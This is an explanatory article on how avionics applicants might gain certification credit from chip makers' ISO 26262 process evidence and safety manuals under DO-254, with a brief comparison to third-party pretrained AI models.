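# Crediting a supplier's process evidence for off-the-shelf avionics components and third-party AI models

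## Why aviation relies on evidence about how a part was designed

Companies that make aircraft electronics, or avionics, increasingly build their equipment around chips made for the consumer, automotive and telecommunications markets. Suppose one such company wants to put an automotive microcontroller into a flight control computer, the unit that turns a pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. A microcontroller is a small computer on a single chip, with a processor, memory, timers and circuits that read sensors and drive other devices. The company can order the chip from a catalogue but cannot see how the chip maker designed it. It must still show the aviation authority that errors in that design will not endanger the aircraft.

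The chip maker's development record looks most promising as evidence where the maker has followed ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The question is how much of that work can count toward DO-254, the avionics standard for design assurance of electronic hardware (published in Europe as ED-80). Similarly, a company that takes a machine-learning model from the firm that trained it receives a finished product whose workings it cannot follow. It may wonder whether a good record of the training could replace testing the model directly.

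In aviation, the applicant, the company seeking approval for the equipment, bears the burden of proof. Thornton (2001) pointed out in *Review of Pending Guidance and Industry Findings on Commercial Off-The-Shelf (COTS) Electronics*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that the objectives of DO-254 apply to both custom and catalogue parts. Applicants still have reasons to want catalogue parts. Schwierz and Forsberg (2017) report in *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* that suitable stand-alone processors are becoming scarce, while microcontrollers have a larger market and can meet most of the design requirements of an avionics unit.

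### Random failures and design errors

A chip can fail because a transistor wears out or a connection cracks after years of heating and cooling. Such failures are random. They affect one copy at a time, and engineers can estimate their rate from tests and service data. Redundancy works well against them. If each of two independent computers has a one in 100,000 chance of failing per flight hour, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours.

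A design error is present in every copy from the start. If a divider circuit returns a wrong result for one rare pair of numbers, two identical computers that receive this pair will both go wrong at the same moment, and comparing their outputs will not reveal the error. Thornton quotes DO-254 as stating that design errors are not statistically predictable and may cross the boundaries between redundant channels. DO-254 also groups radiation upsets with design errors because some of them are just as hard to predict, even though a particle that flips one bit in memory affects a single copy, much as wear does.

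### Simple and complex hardware

Testing can reveal every design error in some hardware. For example, a circuit without memory that lights a warning lamp when at least two of three switches close has eight possible inputs, and an engineer can try all eight. Under DO-254, a hardware item counts as simple only if a comprehensive combination of deterministic tests and analyses can ensure that it works correctly, with no anomalous behaviour, under all foreseeable operating conditions. All other items count as complex. The classification therefore depends on what verification can cover, and only indirectly on the size of the circuit.

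The FAA's advisory circular *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) gives more concrete criteria for deciding whether a bought chip is complex. A chip is complex if it has several functional elements that can interact, a significant number of modes, and settings that send data along different routes. Advanced features such as multiple processor cores are enough by themselves to make it complex. Nearly all modern microcontrollers would count as complex.

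A complex chip can have too many possible configurations to test them all. *Handbook for the Selection and Evaluation of Microprocessors for Airborne Systems* (Green, Marotta and colleagues, 2011) describes a Freescale chip, the MPC8572, with more than 500 registers through which software configures the device. One of these registers has 24 bits that switch parts of the chip on or off, which allows 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 16.8 million, settings. At one millisecond per setting, testing them all would take less than five hours. A second register of the same size would raise the number of combinations to 2<sup>48</sup>, which would take almost 9,000 years to test at the same pace. Those tests would still not cover variations in the data that the chip processes or the order in which events reach it.

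It helps if the applicant uses only one configuration, and avionics practice requires the applicant to define and verify a usage domain, meaning the functions, settings and operating conditions on which the equipment relies. But the rest of the chip is still present and can still disrupt the equipment. Green and colleagues warn that a single flipped bit in the MPC8572's on/off register can disable a processor core, and in experiments erroneous writes to that register made the whole system inoperable. The chip may also have hidden internal states that testing never reaches. Long operation without a failure adds some confidence, within statistical limits that become severe at the low failure rates aviation requires.

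### Design assurance

Aviation uses design assurance to address what tests cannot cover. The developer works in a way that makes errors less likely and easier to find, and keeps records to show it. Under DO-254, the developer plans the work, writes down the requirements, chooses an architecture, works out the detailed design, builds the hardware and prepares it for production. Alongside these steps, the developer carries out validation (checking that the requirements are right), verification (checking that the hardware meets them), configuration management, and process assurance (checking that people followed the plans).

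A requirement might be that a timer must reset the processor within ten milliseconds if the software hangs. The developer links this requirement to the part of the circuit that implements it and to the test that exercises it. A reviewer who follows the links may notice that the timer stops whenever the chip enters a low-power mode, a case that no test covered. Reading the design can reveal a fault that testing would reveal only once it caused a failure.

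How much of this work the applicant must do depends on the design assurance level (DAL), which is based on the worst effect a failure could have. Thornton summarises the levels as follows.

| DAL | Effect of a failure |
|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing |
| B | Serious or potentially fatal injuries to a small number of occupants |
| C | Discomfort or injuries |
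| D | Inconvenience |
| E | No effect on occupants |

A flight control computer is usually assigned level A. For custom chips at levels A and B, the FAA expects the applicant to review the detailed design and its traceability to the requirements, and to have the requirements independently validated. Fewer objectives apply at level C, and at level D the applicant need not use the circular.

This procedure doesn't produce a failure rate. A catastrophic failure should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, and engineers can calculate that probability for random failures. But Schwierz and Forsberg note that no accepted method measures how many design errors remain after a given process. They cite a summary of the resulting attitude, which is that "we will show how hard we have tried" because nobody can demonstrate how well the work has succeeded.

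This is also where the reasoning is weakest, because a careful process can produce a flawed chip, and a manufacturer with quite different practices may produce a very good one. Mahapatra and Ahmad (2006) acknowledge in *Microprocessor Evaluations for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Applications* that a manufacturer's planning may depart from DO-254 and still be good enough for a processor in highly critical equipment.

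### Process evidence, direct verification and credit

DO-254 calls for both process evidence and direct verification. Process evidence consists of records of how people developed a product, including plans, reviews, traceability, audits and change control. The signed minutes of the review that caught the timer fault are an example. Direct verification means testing and analyzing the finished product against its requirements. For example, an engineer might put a real chip in a cold chamber, halt the software on purpose and measure how long the timer takes to reset the processor.

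Credit is a certification authority's acceptance that existing evidence satisfies an objective, so the applicant need not repeat the work. If the chip maker has already run the timer test over the full temperature range, and the authority accepts the results, the applicant has credit for that test. However, Schwierz and Forsberg cite a finding that verification of commercial parts can be more comprehensive than DO-254 requires and still receive no credit, because it does not comply with DO-254.

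In principle, an applicant may use another route. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) allows alternatives in its *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* if they meet the relevant requirements, ensure an equivalent level of safety and have the agency's approval. More detailed rules determine what the authorities accept from a chip supplier in practice.

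### What the buyer of a chip receives

A commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) device is a chip that a supplier develops for many customers in different industries and not under avionics rules. The buyer normally gets a datasheet with the electrical limits and performance, a user manual that explains the functions and settings, and a published list of known errors, called the errata. The manufacturer keeps the detailed design data. Mahapatra and Ahmad report that manufacturers also keep the records of production, testing and validation, which they regard as proprietary.

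Even the published documents can mislead. A chip may contain undocumented logic for the maker's own tests, and a manual may describe a feature that the maker planned and then dropped. Errata help an applicant work around known errors, but a short list may mean either that the design has few errors or that few customers have used it in demanding ways. A buyer can ask for more information under a nondisclosure agreement, but the price may be prohibitive, and some manufacturers will not sell sensitive information at all.

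Avionics firms have little leverage over chip makers. Thornton put military sales at less than 1% of the world electronics market in 2001, and Mahapatra and Ahmad call the avionics industry's demand for processors negligible compared with that of the general market, such as mobile phones. A chip maker has no commercial reason to arrange its work to suit an aviation authority. The FAA therefore holds that nobody has shown chip makers' development processes to be rigorous enough for the safety risks of aviation.

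### Automotive chips and pretrained models

ISO 26262 is attractive because it has already led some chip makers to produce the kind of record that aviation lacks. One of its aims is to avoid design errors, and it grades the required work by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, where D demands the most risk reduction. The maker of a general-purpose chip cannot know whether its product will end up in a brake or a window lift, so it may develop the chip as a "safety element out of context", which means assuming a set of safety requirements and designing the chip to meet them. The maker then writes a safety manual that describes the chip's safety mechanisms and the conditions the integrator must meet. The integrator also has to check that the maker's assumptions hold in the actual system. An accredited body such as TÜV SÜD can assess whether the maker complied with the standard.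 ISO 26262 clearly resembles DO-254, but Schwierz and Forsberg, who compared the two standards process by process, found ISO 26262 less demanding in several places.

A pretrained model is a machine-learning model that someone other than its user has trained, for example a neural network that finds runways in camera images. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often many millions of numbers, which a training program adjusts step by step until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A buyer who obtains the weights can read every number, and in that sense has more than the buyer of a chip, whose maker keeps the detailed design private. But no engineer chose any of these numbers to meet a particular requirement, so they don't amount to a design that a reviewer can trace from requirement to implementation. Even the model's developer has no such design, but can offer a record of the data sources,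 training steps, tests, changes and known faults.

### Attempts to rebuild the missing record

Some applicants tried to write the missing DO-254 documents themselves through reverse engineering, which means working back from the finished product, or a detailed description of it, to the design and the requirements. For a chip, this may involve using the maker's publications, X-ray images or detailed tests. Schwierz and Forsberg write that attempts to do this for a microprocessor failed, and that after some years it was clear the approach was impractical. Their only evidence is a reference to a 2007 guide to avionics certification, but the explanation is easy to believe. A more complex chip has more to reconstruct, and the maker typically supplies no detailed design data to start from.

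Reverse engineering works where engineers can read the lower layer. Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels (2016), in *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems*, present two cases from the certification company Verocel. The first is a software library with openly available source code, which the FAA approved for uses up to level A on the Boeing 787. The second is a pair of programmable logic devices for a military project at level B. Romanski and Daniels worked for Verocel, so they are hardly neutral, but the approvals had already come through when they wrote. They also acknowledge that the method can conceal faults. An engineer who derives a requirement from a faulty circuit may record the fault as intended behaviour, and every later test will then confirm it.

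Testing the processor more thoroughly did not close the gap either. The FAA and several avionics companies spent the first two phases of a five-phase research project looking for a way to test commercial processors at the component level. The project's final report, *Microprocessor Evaluations for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Applications* (Mahapatra, Lee and colleagues, 2011), states that the problem "was becoming unworkable". The project turned instead to safety nets, in which the designer assumes that the chip will misbehave and surrounds it with monitors that detect the misbehaviour and return the system to a safe state.

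A safety net limits the harm a design error can do but does not show whether one exists. Applicants therefore combine it with other evidence, such as service experience and close tracking of the manufacturer's errata and design changes. They seldom use the chip maker's own design process as evidence, according to Schwierz and Forsberg, who think it could support all the other evidence if it proves comparable to the process in DO-254.

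## Comparing ISO 26262 with DO-254, process by process

Many avionics engineers assume that chip makers design their products less rigorously than DO-254 requires. Schwierz and Forsberg searched the literature and found nobody who had carefully substantiated this opinion, so they compared the texts of ISO 26262 and DO-254 and presented the result at an avionics conference in 2017. Section 1.7 of DO-254 allows a company to follow a different process if an evaluation shows that it meets the same objectives with the same level of design assurance. If ISO 26262 passed such an evaluation, a chip maker's compliance with it could spare the applicant some work.

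### How the authors matched the standards

Schwierz and Forsberg chose ISO 26262 because it is widely used, regulates the design process rather than the performance of the product, and aims to avoid design errors. They compared the strictest levels of each standard, ASIL D in ISO 26262 and levels A and B in DO-254 (the same guidance applies to both). From DO-254 they used everything between chapter 3 and Appendix B, and from ISO 26262 they used Part 5, on hardware development, and the passages it refers to in other parts.

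Each process in DO-254 has objectives, which the developer must achieve, and activities, which describe how to achieve them. For example, one objective of requirements capture is to identify, define and document the requirements, and six activities serve it. The requirements in ISO 26262 are about as specific as DO-254's activities, so Schwierz and Forsberg looked for ISO 26262 requirements that matched each activity. They then used these matches to judge how well ISO 26262 would meet the objectives. Both steps took some interpretation, because DO-254 does not map activities to objectives and the two standards use different vocabularies.

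Finally, they rated each process qualitatively on its "integrity level", meaning the confidence that the process keeps design errors out of the finished product. They preferred this term because DAL and ASIL each belong to one industry. They rated ISO 26262 equal to or lower than DO-254 in every process.

The comparison leaves out everything that limits the harm of a fault once it occurs, such as monitors and redundant processor cores. This keeps it focused on design errors. But as Schwierz and Forsberg (2018) point out in *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics*, a follow-up on chip makers' safety manuals, it also excludes the greatest strength of automotive chips, whose makers concentrate on handling random failures.

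### The seven verdicts

The table sets each verdict beside a count of the DO-254 activities for which the authors found a counterpart in ISO 26262.

| DO-254 process | Activities with a counterpart | Verdict on ISO 26262 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 9 of 9 | Equal | Broadly the same planning work |
| Requirements capture | 8 of 8 | Lower | Developers may manage requirements unrelated to safety elsewhere |
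| Conceptual design | 4 of 5 | Equal | Requirements trace to the architecture |
| Detailed design and implementation | 7 of 10 | Lower | Traceability stops before the detailed design |
| Product transition | 5 of 6 | Equal | Very similar preparation for production |
| Validation and verification | 13 of 13 | Lower | Shallower traceability, no independence, less rigorous methods |
| Process assurance | 7 of 7 | Equal | People from outside the team check the work |

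Planning differs only in a detail. Under DO-254, the developer chooses hardware design standards, such as rules for writing circuit descriptions, during planning. ISO 26262 introduces design guidelines later, in the detailed design phase, but Schwierz and Forsberg did not think the delay mattered. ISO 26262 covers subcontractors' work extensively because car makers routinely divide development among many suppliers.

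In conceptual design, the developer decides the chip's architecture, meaning its main blocks and how they interact. ISO 26262 requires a link from each safety requirement to the blocks that implement it. If an unused function could affect safety, the developer must also show that the rest of the design is independent of it. This requirement matters to an avionics company that uses only part of a microcontroller.

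During conceptual design, DO-254 requires designers to send derived requirements back to the people who manage the requirements. ISO 26262 has no explicit counterpart to this activity. A derived requirement is one that the developer adds while interpreting a system requirement or working within a design constraint. For instance, if designers give a timer its own clock, they may need a new requirement that this clock keeps running in every operating mode. Schwierz and Forsberg still rated the standards as equal on conceptual design, because a developer under ISO 26262 can return to the requirements phase at any time. They applied the same reasoning to product transition, the preparation of design and manufacturing data for series production.

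ISO 26262 handles process assurance through "confirmation measures", in which people from a different department or organisation check that the developers followed the plans and that the resulting documents are in order. This satisfies DO-254's requirement for independence in process assurance, but not in verification.

ISO 26262 gets the lower verdict on requirements capture because its scope is narrower. DO-254 covers every requirement that the system design assigns to the hardware, while ISO 26262 covers safety-related requirements and lets the developer manage the rest outside its life cycle. Schwierz and Forsberg worry that two separate sets of requirements could cause misunderstandings that lead to design errors. But they acknowledge that the ISO 26262 design process handles all requirements together, and they call it debatable whether a real project could keep the two sets apart.

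DO-254 requires the developer to trace requirements down to the detailed design, whereas ISO 26262 requires this only down to the conceptual design. ISO 26262 also has no separate implementation process. DO-254 calls for building the hardware with representative manufacturing processes, so that engineers run most of their tests on something very close to the final product. Schwierz and Forsberg found no matching requirement in ISO 26262.

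The same gap in traceability affects verification. DO-254 does not require the developer to test every requirement at the lowest level of the design, and testing the whole chip may be enough. But the traceability links to the detailed design show which parts of it the tests have covered. At levels A and B, DO-254 also requires independent verification, so that designers do not simply check their own work. The comparison found such a requirement in ISO 26262 only for the confirmation measures.

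DO-254 goes further for the two highest levels in its Appendix B, which lists additional methods of gaining assurance. Some concern the architecture or the product's service history, and others are advanced methods of verification:

- Elemental analysis checks whether the tests have exercised each element of the detailed design.
- Safety-specific analysis searches for design errors that could affect the hardware's outputs in ways that matter for the safety of the system.
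- Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a design is correct.

Schwierz and Forsberg judged the verification methods in ISO 26262, which include inspections, reviews and semi-formal methods, less rigorous than these.

### One requirement in both standards

For example, these gaps can affect the requirement from the previous section that a watchdog timer reset the processor within ten milliseconds if the software hangs. Suppose the timer stops in low-power mode because a gate cuts off its clock to save energy.

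Under DO-254, the hardware team records the requirement and links it to the system requirement behind it. During conceptual design, the team assigns it to a watchdog block with its own clock and feeds back the derived requirement that the clock must run in every mode. Someone then validates the new requirement and considers its effect on safety. In the detailed design, the team links both requirements to the logic that implements them, including the counter and the gate on its clock. A reviewer who follows the links can see that low-power mode closes the gate. If the reviewer misses this, the team could still catch it through elemental analysis, which would show that no test closed the gate.

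ISO 26262 handles the requirement well at first. In the current edition of the hardware part, *Product development at the hardware level* (ISO, 2018), clause 6.4.2 gives the timing and detection abilities of a watchdog as examples of properties that belong in the safety requirements. Clause 6.4.7 requires such a mechanism to act within the time for which the system can tolerate the fault, so the standard properly addresses the ten milliseconds. Under clause 7.4.1.5, the chip maker then traces the requirement to elements of the architecture, down to the lowest level of hardware components.

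The required traceability stops there because a note to the clause exempts the detailed design, on the grounds that tracing requirements to each capacitor and resistor would be neither meaningful nor beneficial. This makes sense for a circuit board, where a single resistor rarely reflects a decision about how the product should behave. Clause 7.2 also seems to be written for boards, since it describes the detailed design as schematics of interconnected parts. In a microcontroller, however, the detailed design contains the logic itself, including the faulty gate.

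The chip maker may still find the fault. At ASIL D, ISO 26262 highly recommends inspecting the hardware design and doing a safety analysis that traces failures back to their causes and faults forward to their effects. It also recommends simulation and prototypes where these methods leave questions open. An attentive inspector who reads the clock logic would notice the gate. But nothing in the compulsory record links the requirement to the gate, and the derived requirement about the clock may never have reached the specification.

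The outcome could be worse if the chip maker did not regard the internal timer as a safety mechanism, perhaps because it assumed that every customer would connect an external watchdog. The maker might then leave the timer requirement out of its ISO 26262 specification. An avionics company that relied on the timer would have a compliant chip, but the compliance would not cover the timer.

### How much weight the verdicts bear

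The verdicts depend on judgement because matching activities shows only which passages to compare, not whether a difference between them matters. In the table, 53 of the 58 activities in DO-254 have at least one counterpart in ISO 26262. Four of the five exceptions concern the feedback of derived requirements, and the fifth is the use of representative manufacturing processes. Requirements capture and verification scored lower even though all their activities had counterparts, while conceptual design and product transition scored equal even though each had at least one activity without a counterpart.

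Schwierz and Forsberg made those decisions themselves. They describe no scoring rule or second group of assessors who repeated the exercise, and another pair of engineers might reasonably have treated the missing feedback of derived requirements as a serious gap. In the published mapping, the verification table also mistakenly repeats the three validation objectives, although one row refers to a fourth, so a reader cannot fully retrace that part of the argument.

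The gap in traceability is the firmest finding, because the exemption is explicit in the ISO text. Readers can also check the finding on independence by looking at which activities in the text need an independent person. The finding on requirements capture is the weakest, since the authors partly answer their own objection.

A larger problem is that a standard sets only a minimum, and the chip maker may do more than ISO 26262 requires. It has good commercial reasons to do so in logic design, because correcting a chip after production is expensive and a recall costs far more. A maker that uses commercial design software may routinely trace its requirements into the detailed logic. The maker's actual work would then have no DO-254 gap, but the applicant would need access to the maker's records to show this.

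A company can also comply with ISO 26262 without meeting every requirement as written. Part 2, on the management of functional safety, allows it to tailor the safety activities to its project, or to depart from a requirement if it can justify the departure and the justification passes an evaluation (ISO, 2018). It can even replace a "highly recommended" method if it gives a suitable rationale. Schwierz and Forsberg compared DO-254 with the full set of ASIL D requirements, but a particular compliant chip may not have met them all.

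They also reached no verdict on two relevant subjects. The first is configuration management, which means keeping track of which version of each design file belongs to which version of the chip. They call it important but set it aside because ISO 26262 refers to another standard for it. It matters a great deal to an avionics company, because a chip maker may revise a chip during the decades an aircraft stays in service, and evidence about one revision may not hold for the next.

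They also did not examine the assessment of design tools in detail. Chip designers describe the logic in a specialised language, and software turns the description into a circuit. An error in that software can introduce a fault into a chip whose description is correct. DO-254 and ISO 26262 both address this problem. ISO 26262 has a clause on it in Part 8, which covers supporting processes, and the options include validating the tool and evaluating how its developer made it (ISO, 2018). Whether those options give as much assurance as DO-254 remains an open question.

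For aviation, the study used only DO-254, without the authorities' further guidance on applying it. Such guidance tends to add detail and requirements, so including it could widen the gaps. The current FAA circular, AC 20-152A, did not exist in 2017.

Schwierz and Forsberg call their work a first step and report only a "tendency" for ISO 26262 to fall short of the necessary design assurance. They add that comparing standards cannot establish whether a particular automotive microcontroller has a lower integrity level than DO-254 requires. The study gives good reason to reject ISO 26262 compliance as a complete substitute for DO-254. Its four equal verdicts make partial credit more plausible, particularly for planning and process assurance, but no authority took part in the evaluation.

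### Later editions of ISO 26262

The study used the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which ISO replaced in December 2018. The new edition extends the standard to trucks, buses and motorcycles, and adds material on safety anomalies, cyber security and semiconductors. Chip makers have moved to the new edition. Infineon, for example, describes its AURIX TC3xx microcontrollers as compliant with ISO 26262:2018.

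The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 leaves the main gaps in place. It still exempts the detailed design from traceability. Under clause 7.2 of the hardware part, developers handle safety and non-safety requirements within one development process. But the specification of non-safety requirements is listed only as information that developers "can" consider, not as a document they must have. The traceability rule and the review of the finished design apply to safety requirements, so even if one process handles all the requirements, it need not produce an equally good record of the non-safety ones.

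The clause on verifying the hardware design does not itself call for an independent reviewer, and its list of methods includes neither formal proof nor anything like elemental analysis. At ASIL C and D, it recommends formal inspections over the looser walk-throughs.

The most relevant addition is Part 11, *Guidelines on application of ISO 26262 to semiconductors* (ISO, 2018), which explains how to apply the standard inside a chip. It describes how to divide a chip for analysis, how to distribute an estimated failure rate across each section's failure modes, and how to treat purchased design blocks. If a block's supplier provides no supporting information, the chip maker may have to argue from the block's record in use. Where that argument does not apply, the chip maker can add protection around the block, such as a second block of a different design. The chip maker is then in much the same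 position as an avionics company that buys the whole chip.

Part 11 is purely informative, so it cannot close a gap in the requirements. A chip maker can comply with ISO 26262 without adopting the possible interpretations it offers of the other parts. Part 11 may also add to the uncertainty about traceability. It treats a whole chip as a "component" and its processor as a "part", while the standard's hardware requirements call for tracing down to the lowest level of components. Taken literally, this would let the required tracing stop at the chip as a whole. A maker would probably go further, since it must demonstrate that its safety mechanisms work, but the standard does not specify how far into the chip's internal blocks the tracing must go.

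ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. On 14 October 2026, it opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of the hardware part and a ballot on the draft of the supporting processes part. The semiconductor guidance was still a working draft in March 2026, when ISO closed the comment period on it. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) gave 2027 as the likely publication year. For avionics, the most useful change would be a requirement to trace safety requirements into the detailed logic of a chip. The scope statements in the drafts' catalogue entries don't show whether the new edition will include one.

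Nobody seems to have published a comparison using the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, or an assessment of a real chip maker's process against DO-254. Schwierz and Forsberg planned such an assessment and had contacted a manufacturer, but their 2018 paper restates the original result and turns to documents that anyone can obtain. The obstacle may be access to manufacturers' design data. *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Airborne Electronic Hardware Assurance Methods* (Mutuel, 2017), a Thales study for the FAA, names ISO 26262 as a source of assurance processes that suit microcontrollers, but finds that design data for complex microcontrollers are not available in the detail that development assurance would need.

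### What a certificate attests

An avionics company that cannot see the chip maker's records may at least receive a certificate from an organisation that has seen some of them, such as TÜV SÜD. The organisation certifies that the maker developed the chip in compliance with ISO 26262 at a given ASIL.

42how, a Chinese website about electric and smart cars, divides the confirmation measures in ISO 26262 into confirmation reviews, functional safety audits and functional safety assessments. A confirmation review examines key documents such as the safety plan and the safety analyses. An audit checks whether the company follows its plans and the standard. An assessment uses both to judge whether the product has achieved functional safety. According to ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, a guide to automotive software from the German electrical industry association, compliance requires an accepted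 safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for its purpose. Compliance at the higher ASILs also requires an assessment, and the assessor must be more independent as the ASIL rises.

Assessment is also a commercial service. DNV's *Automotive functional safety assessment (ISO 26262)* offers process evaluation, gap analysis and independent confirmation measures, and presents compliance as a way for suppliers to stand out. The assessor's judgement still has value because its reputation depends on sound work. But no government authority requires or supervises compliance with ISO 26262, and the standard does not specify how a certification organisation and its client should deal with each other, so two certificates with the same wording may rest on different amounts of scrutiny.

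A certificate for a general-purpose chip also depends on the maker's assumptions about its use. ISO gives the example of a memory that corrects single-bit errors and reports them to the processor. The chip maker assumes that software will handle the reports, but the customer leaves that software out because it would slow the system down. The memory still works as designed, but the safety analysis no longer describes the customer's system. A certificate issued before the customer's decision cannot reflect it.

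An aviation authority, by contrast, is legally responsible for approving the aircraft, and it reviews a named applicant's proposal to use the chip for a known function at a known assurance level. In DO-254's certification liaison process, the applicant explains its plans to the authority and shows that it has carried them out. Schwierz and Forsberg had to omit this process from their comparison because ISO 26262 contains nothing comparable. For complex commercial chips, the authority may also open a separate document, which EASA calls a certification review item and the FAA an issue paper. This document covers the authority's concerns and how the applicant's whole strategy for the chip addresses them, from the design evidence to the monitors around the chip.

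The automotive assessor has one advantage over both the applicant and the authority. Schwierz and Forsberg suppose that chip makers will show a certification organisation documents that they would not show a customer, so the assessor may have read the detailed design that the avionics company will never see. However, ISO 26262 does not require the assessor to trace the timer requirement to the gate on the timer's clock, and the assessor can properly issue a certificate without doing so.

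Schwierz and Forsberg wanted to know how assessors inspect a chip maker's work, what they focus on, and how this compares with an aviation authority's review. Without those details, an applicant can use the certificate to support a claim that the chip maker planned its work and had outsiders check it. The applicant would need the assessor's report or the chip maker's own records to claim anything about how the chip maker carried the requirements into the detailed design.

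## What the safety manuals of three automotive chips contribute

An avionics company may never see an ISO 26262 assessor's report, but anyone can download the safety manuals of many automotive chips. Schwierz and Forsberg based their 2018 study on three of these manuals. Aviation authorities already had a separate procedure for commercial chips, because the makers of these chips do not follow DO-254. After finding ISO 26262 weaker than DO-254 as a design process, Schwierz and Forsberg asked whether an applicant would find that procedure easier with an ISO 26262 chip than with, for example, a telecommunications chip.

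### Sixteen activities and two claims

The procedure came from certification memorandum CM-SWCEH-001, which is non-binding guidance. Its first issue, EASA's *Development Assurance of Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2011), lists sixteen numbered activities for commercial chips at levels A to C. Schwierz and Forsberg used the 2012 revision. Both versions predate AMC 20-152A, which now covers commercial devices.

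The memorandum does not explain how the activities together support a case for using a chip, so Schwierz and Forsberg reconstructed the argument. It makes two claims: that the device performs as its maker describes, without anomalous behaviour, and that the device, as used, satisfies the requirements of the equipment. An applicant needs both because the maker designed the chip without knowing the equipment. For example, a timer may reset the processor in twenty milliseconds, as its datasheet specifies, but be unsuitable for a computer that needs a reset within ten.

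Testing is almost enough to support the first claim for a simple chip, but the applicant can test a complex chip only within its usage domain and needs indirect evidence that the design is mature. The table lists the activities, the claim each one supports and whether an ISO 26262 chip helps.

| No. | What the applicant should do | Claim | Does an ISO 26262 chip help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classify the chip as simple, complex or highly complex | Both | Not assessed |
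| 2 | Archive the manuals, datasheet and errata | Both | Not assessed |
| 3 | Assess the design data or, failing that, the maker's quality management and production | As described | No |
| 4 | Define the usage domain | As described | Yes |
| 5 | Validate the usage domain against the equipment's requirements, and verify it on the chip | Both | Yes, for verification |
| 6 | Show how the maker publishes errata and that new ones become rarer | As described | Yes |
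| 7 | Assess the safety effect of every erratum | As described | Yes |
| 8 | Record its own experience with the chip | As described | Not assessed |
| 9 | Check how the maker controls and announces changes | As described | Yes |
| 10 | Analyse the impact of each change | As described | Yes |
| 11 | Verify and validate the chip's integration with the board and software | Meets requirements | Yes |
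| 12 | Work out the chip's failure modes and rates as configured | Meets requirements | Yes |
| 13 | Document service experience | As described | No |
| 14 | Show that the design is stable and mature | As described | No |
| 15 | Add protection outside the chip if its failure alone could be catastrophic | Meets requirements | Not assessed |
| 16 | Show that the chip can keep separate functions from disturbing each other | As described | Yes |

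The number of activities that apply depends on the assurance level, the chip's complexity and its service experience. Schwierz and Forsberg assumed level A and a highly complex chip. Under the memorandum, a microcontroller is highly complex if, for instance, it has several processors on a shared bus or complex peripherals that depend on each other. At level A, all sixteen activities apply to such a chip if it has little service experience.

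The activities do not cover the processor core. Applicants assure the core by following DO-178, the avionics software standard, which includes testing the software on the actual chip. This approach assumes that the rest of the chip does not interfere with the software. Mutuel recommends analysing this assumption and, if the core and the peripherals depend on each other, assessing the whole device under the software standard and the guidelines for aircraft systems.

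### What the manuals contain

ISO 26262 gives only an example of what a safety manual might contain, so Schwierz and Forsberg looked at what chipmakers had published. They used the 2014 manual for the NXP MPC5744P, the 2018 manual for the ST SPC56ELx and the 2016 manual for the Texas Instruments TMS570LC4x. All three chips are intended for uses up to ASIL D. Schwierz and Forsberg did not check whether the chips would suit an aircraft, for example in their resistance to cosmic radiation or their choice of interfaces. All three manuals cover the chip's safety architecture and the conditions that the integrator must meet.

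The safety architecture has three layers, with the strongest protection around the parts that run software. Two identical cores execute the same program, one slightly behind the other, and the chip compares their results. Engineers call this delayed lock-step, and the delay makes it less likely that a single disturbance will corrupt the same step in both cores. *Ultra-Reliable MPC574xP MCU for Automotive and Industrial Safety Applications*, NXP's product page for the family, also lists lock-step for the unit that moves data without the processor's help.

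The chip protects data with error-correcting codes, adding check bits to each piece of data and using them to detect or repair flipped bits. According to NXP's *Error Correction Codes Implemented on MPC5744P* (2021), the sending end of each bus transfer in the MPC5744P generates the code and the receiving end checks it. The protection therefore covers the path between memory and core as well as the memory itself.

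Peripherals, such as communication ports, depend mainly on software checks, which might add redundant information to each message. The third layer, which contains the debugging functions, has no protection, and the makers advise customers not to use these functions in an operational safety system.

The manuals also give the worst-case time the hardware takes to detect a fault, how it signals the fault and which safe state it enters. An applicant can compare these times with how long the equipment can tolerate a fault.

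The integrator completes the design by meeting certain conditions, which may include adding an external circuit that supervises the power supply, or software that uses the internal safety mechanisms in a prescribed way. The stated purpose of STMicroelectronics' *SPC574K72xx safety manual* (2014), written for a related chip, is to provide the "conditions of use" in ASIL D applications.

Almost all of this protection is aimed at random failures, and the published errata of the MPC5744P show why that matters to aviation. NXP's *MPC5744P_1N15P* (2025), the errata list for one version of the chip, includes an incorrect branch displacement in the processor core at certain memory boundaries, which can make the program jump to the wrong instruction. Two cores of the same design would normally make the same wrong jump, so lock-step would not reveal it. NXP's *MPC5744P_1N65H Mask Set Errata*, for another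 version, records that this erratum was added in January 2017, two and a half years after the safety manual in the sample.

### Results by activity

Schwierz and Forsberg left out the work that an applicant can do for any chip with little or no help from its maker, because counting it would have exaggerated the value of ISO 26262. They therefore excluded activities 1, 2 and 8, and the validation half of activity 5, since only the applicant knows the equipment's requirements.

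They also left out activity 15, which covers protection outside the chip. The memorandum calls for this protection wherever the chip could cause a catastrophe without any other fault, including when identical chips in redundant computers malfunction together. Schwierz and Forsberg note that applicants cannot claim credit for on-chip redundancy against such common errors. A flight control computer with an ASIL D microcontroller would therefore still need a monitor or a dissimilar second channel.

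The paper reports a benefit for nine of the twelve remaining activities. The manuals help most with the usage domain, because they explain how to disable functions, test the active ones and set the initial configuration. Suppose a manual states that the watchdog timer stops in low-power mode and that software must therefore block this mode. The applicant can add this condition to the usage domain, test that the block works and avoid the fault without seeing the clock logic. This helps only if the chip maker knows about the behaviour and has documented it.

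The paper's weakest "yes" is for activity 16, on partitioning, which it treats as part of the usage domain without presenting separate evidence. Some microcontrollers have a memory management unit, which restricts each program to its own area of memory, but Mutuel considers such units insufficient for the robust partitioning that avionics functions need.

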